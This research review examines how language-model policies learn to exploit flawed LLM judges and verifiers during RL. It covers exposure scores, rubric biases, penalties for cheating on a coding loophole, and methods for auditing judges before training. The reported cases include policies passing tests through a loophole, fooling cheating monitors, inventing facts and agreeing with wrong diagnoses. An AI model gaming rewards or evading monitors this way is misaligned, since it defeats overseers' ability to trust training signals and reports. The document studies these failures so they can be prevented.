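They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and 14 known patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues' probes. The policy wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or 0.03 times per training step, so a run of 300 steps would give it little chance to learn them.

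The researchers therefore seeded the patterns before RL. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with worthless ones. Each pattern's dose was 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the doses between them, so that every pattern had each dose once. The dose does not affect how often a judge accepts a pattern, so if RL against the same judge leads to a different pattern when the doses change, propensity is the likely reason.

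To measure both factors, they sampled 4,000 answers from each version of the policy on each set of problems, about 5% of the number generated in one training run, and showed every judge each pattern on 471 problems. They recorded all the exposure scores before RL began.

The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. In the 24 core runs, each of the three seeded policies trained against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more runs tested three other judges on the hard problems. The last three were controls, in which a policy without seeded patterns trained on hard problems against the judge that was easiest to fool. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all answers that were wrong, showed that pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

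### Which score named the right pattern

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 seeded runs and in none of the controls.

| Score before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

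The AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one, with 0.5 for guessing. The false-positive rate does well on this measure because it rules out the many patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts, but it is much worse at predicting which of the accepted patterns a model will exploit. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity without having the highest value of either.

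The researchers assumed that a judge with lower static accuracy would be easier to exploit. The figure of 0.379 means that the opposite was closer to the truth in these runs. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the least accurate of the four core judges in one run out of three, each of the two in the middle in all three, and the most accurate in none. Four judges are too few to show that accuracy is generally misleading, and the comparison is uneven because accuracy gives all 14 patterns in a run the same score. Still, a developer could not have used accuracy to decide which of these judges to avoid.

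These experiments also suggest that Huang and colleagues got their result because their probes averaged over many strings of each kind. Propensity can't explain why their two judges fared differently, because both training runs started from the same policy. When Lyu and colleagues tested the specific symbol that the 7-billion-parameter policy had learned to write, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original judge on only 13%. A string's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.

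When Lyu and colleagues trained against both judges on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three sets of doses. It also exploited the original judge, but only with the one set that gave a pattern enough exposure. Exploiting the original judge required a policy that wrote the right kind of answer often enough, but not a stronger model, since this policy was much smaller than Huang and colleagues'.

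### Predictions recorded in advance

The researchers did ten further runs to test predictions they had recorded before training. In four of these runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the four, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

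The other six runs used policies with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In four runs, this was the pattern the policy wrote more often, and in the other two, it was the pattern the judge accepted more often.

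Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step of about 281 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the time. By this rule, the two patterns in the example above would take over after roughly 90 and 120 steps. This inverse relationship makes sense if a pattern must be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before policies exploit it. In the main runs, the exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The forecast's 90% range runs from about half to almost twice the predicted step, and in the six two-pattern runs exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted time.

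### Why exploitation needed hard problems

In the main runs, models exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, they exploited no patterns, even those with an exposure as high as 9.4.

The reason lies in how GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, uses rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judges' errors, give the standard formula. For each answer in a group of answers to the same problem:

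advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The next table applies the formula to groups of eight answers, where each answer has a reward of 1 or 0.

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
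| 5 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
| 8 | 0 | No rejected answers |

On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only accepted answer in its group, so it receives a large advantage. On an easy problem, several correct answers are also accepted, so its advantage is much smaller. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the advantage of an accepted worthless answer was about 2.6 times as large on their hard problems as on their easy ones. Some RL algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation, but the ratio would still be slightly more than two, because subtracting the group's average already gives rare successes a larger advantage.

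Rejected answers matter too, because a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers overall. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers, training reinforces the example's pattern with a 60% false-positive rate. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 65%, training makes that pattern rarer, even though it still receives 3.1 rewards per step. The pattern with a 90% false-positive rate would become more common on both kinds of problem.

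Lyu and colleagues turned this into a second score, which replaces the false-positive rate with the pattern's expected advantage. The new score ranked the same winners first and raised the AUROC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by scoring patterns on easy problems lower. It also explains why the pattern that exposure ranked first failed in one of the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted that top-ranked pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so writing the pattern barely raised the chance of acceptance.

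*SimHack* provides similar evidence from 325 RL runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes in the tests. Training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left for later, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. But their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and they did not train on hard and easy problems from a single source, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

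### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The replacement's exposure before training was between 0.9 and 1.5, while every first exploit in the main runs had an exposure of at least about 1.9.

Group averages also explain this. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. If the judge accepts the first pattern 60% of the time, that pattern no longer has an advantage, but a pattern accepted 90% of the time does. In all six runs with a second exploit, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. A long run may therefore end with the pattern that fools the judge most reliably, unless the policy has stopped writing it by then. In one run it had stopped, and the first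 pattern stayed dominant.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, problems with whole-number answers and runs of 300 steps. The 12 main runs that showed exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. The detectors could recognise only the 14 known patterns. A stronger policy might invent others, and an audit cannot calculate the exposure of a pattern that nobody has thought of.

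The biggest limitation is that the propensities were raised artificially. Without seeding, the policy never exploited the judge, so these runs can't show that exposure would predict hacking that arises naturally. The effect of the dose itself also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), although exploitation rose with the dose, as expected. Among the core runs, the policy exploited the pattern in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest.

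Policies do find such flaws without seeding, as they did in Huang and colleagues' runs. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. Even if their policy had written worthless answers as rarely as the smaller policy did, it would have produced almost one per step. Exploitation needed an exposure of 1.9 in the smaller runs, but that figure probably does not apply to such large batches, because each update averages over all the answers and a single reward counts for less.

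Other experiments support combining the two factors. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study in which Egashira and colleagues built flaws into a rule-based judge for arithmetic. The damage depended on how often the policy initially wrote the text that triggered a flaw, multiplied by how much that text raised the reward. One trigger reduced the policy's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the policy ignored another that worked only half the time. The survey also cites runs in which the policy found the flaw itself. In one set, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

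In *SimHack*, a policy that hacked more often at the start did not always reach widespread hacking sooner. The loopholes earned reward whenever the policy used them, so exposure depended only on propensity, but the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. These settings are the same for every flaw within a run, so exposure may be better at ranking the flaws in one run than at comparing runs with different settings.

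Newer judges may also be harder to fool with these patterns. Lyu and colleagues tested a recent 27-billion-parameter model that accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, and they did not train against it because no pattern had enough exposure. But one of their extra judges, a 35-billion-parameter model from 2026, accepted a single symbol as a correct answer on 85% of problems.

### When the policy already does what the judge overrates

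Sometimes most of the policy's answers already do what the judge overrates. Propensity then matters less, and an audit of the judge alone can predict more. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) trained a policy to explain access-control decisions by citing the facts behind them. A program could calculate exactly which facts mattered. One flawed judge checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. The policy learned to cite almost everything. The judge's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead gave a true score of 0.87.

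Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the type of failure but not its size. The judge that looked worst in the static test checked only the decision and ranked explanations no better than chance, but it did less harm than the judge that ignored irrelevant facts. Almost every answer earned its full reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score fell only to 0.71.

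### Judges that grade by rubric

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Policies can exploit these judges with worthless text, but also with ordinary features of good answers, such as polite closings or extra detail.

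Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a rubric judge by giving a fixed bonus to any answer with a certain feature. They tried four features on two tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. They suggest that in the other two the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time, which fits the idea of exposure.

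Hacking started at widely different times among the six, even though the bonus was the same size. It started earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, as measured by an odds ratio (the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does).

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
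| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical advice | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, so it can spread before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. Exposure leaves this out because it counts only rewards for wrong answers. But six runs are too few to separate this effect from differences in how common each feature was at the start. The odds ratios also came from the first 60 steps of training, so they are an early warning rather than a forecast from before training.

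Once hacking began, five of the six features spread rapidly, but the fixed format spread slowly. When the researchers prompted the policy to use each feature, it managed the fixed format only 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used judges with their natural flaws. They trained policies on medical and science questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three frontier models as the reference. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, compared with about 5% for the strong judge.

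This static test ranked the judges correctly. During training, the researchers measured how often all three reference models rejected a criterion that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, that rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The static test could not have shown that the rate would rise during training with only one of the judges.

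The kinds of error were more predictable than their number. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, another third to answers that only implied what the criterion required, and the rest to answers on roughly the right topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Unlike in Lyu and colleagues' runs, no single trick became dominant, perhaps because a rubric divides the reward among many criteria and one trick rarely satisfies them all. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes any single trick even less reliable and raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 7%.

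A stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After training against the strong judge on medical questions, the reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. False-positive rates, and therefore exposure, miss this flaw if they count only verdicts that are wrong under the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the untrained policy's answers were also preferred without the rubric in their other three main runs.

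## LLM judges that score alike before training and differently during it

The two rubric judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared already differed in a static test, and the weaker one also did worse in training. Wong and colleagues compared judges that scored almost the same in a static test and found that they differed once a policy was trained against them.

### A judge that penalises cheating

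The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, learned to write Python programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. A loophole let the policy pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers did not prompt or fine-tune the policy to use the loophole, but it learned to do so in all ten runs without a judge.

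They then added a judge that read each answer and looked for cheating. Its instructions described cheating in general terms without mentioning the loophole. Each time the judge flagged an answer, the policy lost 3 points. The policy wrote 256 answers per step for 400 steps. The researchers ran each setup ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. A run counted as a failure if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the policy almost stopped solving problems. Afterwards, the researchers closed the loophole and measured how many new problems the policy could solve.

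The policy answered without reasoning first, so the judges had only its answers to score. When judges also read a model's reasoning, penalising what it reveals can make the reasoning less informative.

### Similar scores, different results

The static test used 1,577 answers, some from the untrained policy and others from runs without a judge in which the policy had learned to cheat.

| Judge | Static accuracy | Cheating answers caught | Other answers wrongly flagged |
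|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% |

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 score almost the same as judges before training. But the policy trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, while the one trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than before training. Judges with higher scores on a general index of model capability tended to lose less accuracy during training, and the policies trained against them cheated less. General capability therefore predicted training results better than a test of the judging task did.

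This static test was more realistic than most because its cheating answers came from real RL runs. But those runs had no judge, so training had not favoured cheats that a judge would miss.

The link to capability is tentative because it rests on only four judges, but Wang's experiments on school mathematics partly support it. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Size alone is a poor guide across families, since two other judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters accepted 89% and 76%. Wang's static measurements did help predict how badly each judge would be fooled, perhaps because Wang's judges differed much more at the start. A static test may separate a poor judge from a good one but fail to rank several good ones.

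Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### Judges with random errors

Wong and colleagues simulated judges with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate the effect of how many errors a judge makes from the effect of what kind they are. The simulated judges with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving what the policy learned about programming.

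A policy can learn to produce more of the kinds of cheating that a real judge tends to miss, so the judge's catch rate can fall during training. The simulated 90% judge misses cheating answers at random, which gives the policy no pattern to learn. Its catch rate therefore stays at 90% throughout training, however the policy changes.

Random errors still affect which behavior pays. Wong and colleagues worked this out for the 90% judge, assuming that every program compiles:

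- A cheating answer earns 3.5 points and has a 90% chance of a 3-point penalty, so its expected reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- A genuine attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually takes off, and has a 10% chance of a mistaken penalty. Its expected reward is 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Genuine attempts pay more, so training should favour them. The same arithmetic gives a different answer for less accurate judges.

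| Accuracy of a judge with random errors | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for a genuine attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

If the policy solves a share *s* of the problems, genuine attempts earn more reward than cheating only when the judge's accuracy is above 1 − *s*/2. That threshold is 82.5% for a solve rate of 35% and 90% for a solve rate of 20%. Even with the 90% judge, cheating therefore earns more reward on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time, which is another reason why hard problems encourage exploitation.

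The size of the penalty also matters. If it were 1.5 points, cheating would earn 2.0 even with a perfect judge, more than the 1.55 for a genuine attempt. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties failed to stop cheating. Heavy penalties suppressed it better but increased the pressure on the policy to adapt to the judge. In one setup with a double penalty that rose with the judge's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a policy that wrote almost no correct programs.

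The comparison between real and simulated judges is not entirely fair, because Qwen3 235B caught only 67% of cheating answers in the static test. The researchers had set its threshold to avoid flagging genuine ones. At that rate, cheating would earn about 1.48 points and a genuine attempt 1.45, so the judge was slightly too lenient even before the policy adapted. Part of the 90% judge's advantage comes from catching more cheating answers at the start.

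The 70% judge is the more informative case. Before training, it appeared to give cheating a much larger advantage than Qwen3 235B did, yet it did no worse in training. This is still limited evidence, because most runs against the real judges ended in cheating, which left little room for another judge to do worse.

Four of ten runs also learned to cheat when the researchers used perfect verdicts to remove cheating answers from training instead of penalising them. The verdicts did not count an answer as cheating if it used the loophole but also solved the problem, so training continued to reinforce use of the loophole.

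### What makes an error learnable

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge's errors random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can change as the model being trained learns to trigger or avoid them.

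In arithmetic experiments with controlled checker errors, random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted answers close to the true value, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving. A judge with fewer errors at the start can do more damage. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the range of wrong answers it accepted was halved, but the policy ended up worse, probably because training now pushed the policy's answers in one direction.

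Systematic rejections of correct answers were less harmful in these experiments. One checker rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally.

A policy can't always get around such rejections. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" for half the reward. Among 750 training questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to answer 98% of the 187 questions about such capitals whose answers it had known, although none of the 187 had appeared in training. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss.

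Yue and Vance also tested consistent errors with no visible pattern, using an arbitrary rule that rewarded about 35% of wrong answers and always gave the same verdict on a given answer to a given question. The policies memorised many of the rewarded answers, so after training the rule rewarded 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, which is no better than chance. A policy can thus learn to exploit an error on one question without learning anything it can use on others. When the researchers instead rejected correct answers on recognisable kinds of question, 77–87% of the effect carried over to new questions.

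### Is an imperfect judge good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but mainly about random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for some groups of answers. With no errors, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. The score was less than one percentage point lower with error rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. The true losses at error rates up to 30% could be larger, because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting.

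Frequent errors did little harm when they reversed every result in a group, because GRPO compares answers within a group. Such a reversal turns each answer's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)A − *p*A = (1 − 2*p*)A. At an error rate of 30%, the average signal is 40% as strong as before but still points in the right direction. Errors in individual test results can scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. Even when errors are random, their effect depends on whether they affect whole groups or individual results, as well as on their rate.

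*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study, finds a similar threshold. It predicts that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. That condition is not enough in Wong and colleagues' experiment, where the judge controls only part of the reward. Their 70% judge flags more cheating answers than genuine ones, but cheating still earns a higher reward. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, while a Qwen model tolerated 40%.

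Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after the true score began to fall. This resembles Wong and colleagues' result, but each judge was used in only one training run, and the two judges also differed in accuracy.

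The two studies therefore agree about random errors, and Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) addresses this gap by measuring the fixed errors of real test suites. Such errors need not be disastrous if the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which incomplete tests inflated the reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on new problems.

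### Fooling judges that took no part in training

A second judge may not catch a policy that has learned the quirks of the first. Wong and colleagues tested this with answers from three training runs against Qwen3 235B, whose accuracy had fallen by 43%. Three judges that the policy had never trained against also lost accuracy: 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The uncertainty is large (the interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12% to 48%), so the results don't show that the unfamiliar judges were harder to fool.

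Some of the fall in accuracy may come from a larger share of cheating answers rather than from new ways of cheating. If every answer late in training were a cheat of the kind in the static test, Qwen3 235B's accuracy would drop from 86% to 67%, the share of cheats it caught in that test. The same change would lower DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points and Kimi K2.5's by about 5. Most of the fall for those two judges must have another cause, probably that the policy's cheats had become harder to recognise.

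Shared errors among judges would explain the transfer. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges was more accurate than its members, but policies trained against it still refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. A second judge can therefore miss the same exploitation as the first, so agreement between them is weak evidence that training has gone well.

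A judge can deteriorate even when the policy doesn't visibly cheat. Wong and colleagues also used probes to look for signs of cheating in the policy's activations. In one run, the policy never started to cheat, but the share of known cheating answers that the probe detected fell from 89% to 48%. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have caught much less of the cheating than its original score suggested.

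### Better judges for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues applied their findings to two other tasks. In the first, the policy answered patients' questions and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the second, it wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, which led it to invent facts.

They changed the original setups in three main ways. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

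| Task | Method | Change in cheating compared with no judge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Improved judge | −23.2 |
| Medical advice | Improved probe | −22.4 |
| Biographies | Improved judge | −86.2 |
| Biographies | Improved probe | −9 |

On medical advice, both methods reduced cheating to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. The improved judge also stopped the policy from filling biographies with invented facts. But the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 49% for a policy trained without the extra reward for detail.

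The original judges' static scores were a useful warning on these tasks. The medical judge caught only 14% of cheating answers. The biography judge flagged 29% of cheating answers and 25% of the others, so it could barely tell them apart, and it did not reduce cheating in training. When the researchers undid the changes one at a time, they found that both the lower threshold and the more capable judge were critical for biographies. Easier examples and dropping flagged answers slightly worsened the results for the biography probe, so the coding experiments did not predict the effect of every change.

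## Designing studies that anticipate training against the judge

Most of the tests that failed to predict training outcomes measured a judge once, on answers from a policy that had not yet adapted to it. A research team can imitate some of that adaptation without training, then use a short training run to look for problems the imitation missed. The checks that need the fewest resources should come first, since a bad result can make the later steps unnecessary.

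### Choosing tasks and measures

The team should start with tasks that have known answers, even if it eventually wants to train on tasks without them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the policy has become more accurate or only more convincing. The tasks should also leave room for improvement. Wong and colleagues want training to raise performance even after they close the loophole. If training can't do that, the policy can increase its reward only by cheating, and the study will exaggerate the danger. The study will also exaggerate the danger if its problems are much harder than those in the planned training run, because exploits increase reward most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

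The known answers also need checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to raise a score. In one case, a wrong label led the rewriting model to delete correct rules from the prompt. In another, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although they could solve only 68% of the cases without them. Wahi now includes "canary" cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

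The team should record proposal accuracy and judge accuracy separately, along with how much more a correct answer earns than a wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29.

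A judge that accepts everything scores zero on this measure, however accurate it is. Such a judge would have been right more than 90% of the time when the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems.

In a test with 100 questions, debate had the largest difference, and consultancy did worse than a judge with no help. The researchers prompted models to play the honest and dishonest roles and did not train any, so the measure describes the incentive at the start of training, and nobody has checked whether it predicts the results.

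*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds another useful measure, the share of answer groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Those groups give GRPO no training signal, however accurate the judge is.

### Sampling the policy and auditing the judge

Next, the team samples several thousand answers from the starting policy, sorts them into kinds and has the judge score them. The team can then calculate each kind's propensity and false-positive rate, and from these its exposure.

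*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a preregistered test of a similar audit. The reward came from about three unit tests per programming problem. Before training, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the audit counted those that passed these tests but failed a larger set of about 105. During RL, wrong programs earned the most reward on the problems the audit had marked as leaky (correlation 0.80).

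The damage was much smaller than this might suggest. After 400 steps, the policy was 0.2 percentage points less accurate on new problems than one trained with the larger set of tests. The share of reward going to the wrong programs stayed about the same throughout, so the policy does not seem to have learned to produce more of them. An audit can show which errors a judge will reward without showing how much training against that judge will harm the policy.

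The audit also shows whether the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer far more often than the rest, that kind needs attention.

The policy's own answers will rarely contain exploits it has not yet discovered. Fuzzing, a software-testing method, looks for them by feeding a program many deliberately odd inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers, the programs that check answers automatically. Ray ran each odd answer through two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. An answer that only the buggy verifier accepts points to a flaw the developer can fix.

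The buggy mathematics verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers because it marked an answer correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the text. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. However, stricter checkers can fail to read more of the answers. In a test of existing software, one checker could read 90% of the answers but accepted some that mentioned the right number without marking it as final. A stricter checker rejected those but could read only 76% of the answers.

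Ray used simple search over a fixed list of answer templates instead of training a neural model. The search quickly found the bugs, which shows that feedback from the verifier is enough to locate them. It doesn't show that a language model would find them. RL can also find exploits that nobody put on the list. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These strings overwhelmed the model judging them until the researchers added a style check.

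### Extrapolating to rare outputs

An audit of a few thousand answers can also miss behavior that appears only on unusual prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely such behavior is on prompts they have not tried. For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model's output shows the behavior, which can be tiny but still above zero. They convert it to a score:

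ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then for the highest scores the relationship is roughly a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample, then extrapolate to a larger n. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −ln p by a third. The fitted line therefore predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a p of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least 1.7%.

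Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The method's forecasts were checked against results from larger samples of prompts, not against results from training. A team could use the method to estimate whether any prompt in a full training set is likely to produce an answer that the judge overrates. The forecast would apply only to the model at the start of training, because training changes how likely each prompt is to produce such an answer.

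### Optimizing every player

The team can let the judge pick the best of N answers, increase N, and plot the judge's score against true accuracy. The warning sign is a fall in accuracy as the score rises. N should go high enough to raise the score substantially, since accuracy may start to fall only at larger values.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence that best-of-N selection can anticipate the effects of training against a judge. Zhou had Qwen3 models judge their own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. The models had to answer without reasoning, which kept accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Best-of-N selection on code and competition mathematics produced the same pattern without training.

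Before training, Zhou also calculated a risk score by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of the policy's answers that were wrong. The score correctly ranked the settings by how far acceptance later exceeded accuracy. The share of wrong answers matters because it limits how large that gap can be. If 90% of answers are correct, acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most 10 points.

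In a debate, the critic has to adapt as well. Nested best-of-N adapts it by selecting the most damaging critiques, but can miss tactics that a critic develops only during RL, such as condemning every solution, which the Qwen critic learned to do in the July 2026 runs. Ordinary prompted critics seldom bluff, so a team can also prompt a critic to attack correct answers by any means and add its most successful false objections to the judge's audit.

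### Recording predictions and running a pilot

Before any RL, the team should write down which failure it expects, roughly when, and what result would prove the prediction wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* decided in advance that a loss of 1.5 points of accuracy would count as important. Without such a threshold, the team could easily treat almost any result as confirmation.

The pilot can use a small model and a few hundred training steps, but it should include several runs of each setup and a comparison in which the model is rewarded for true correctness. That comparison separates failures of the judge from failures of the training recipe.

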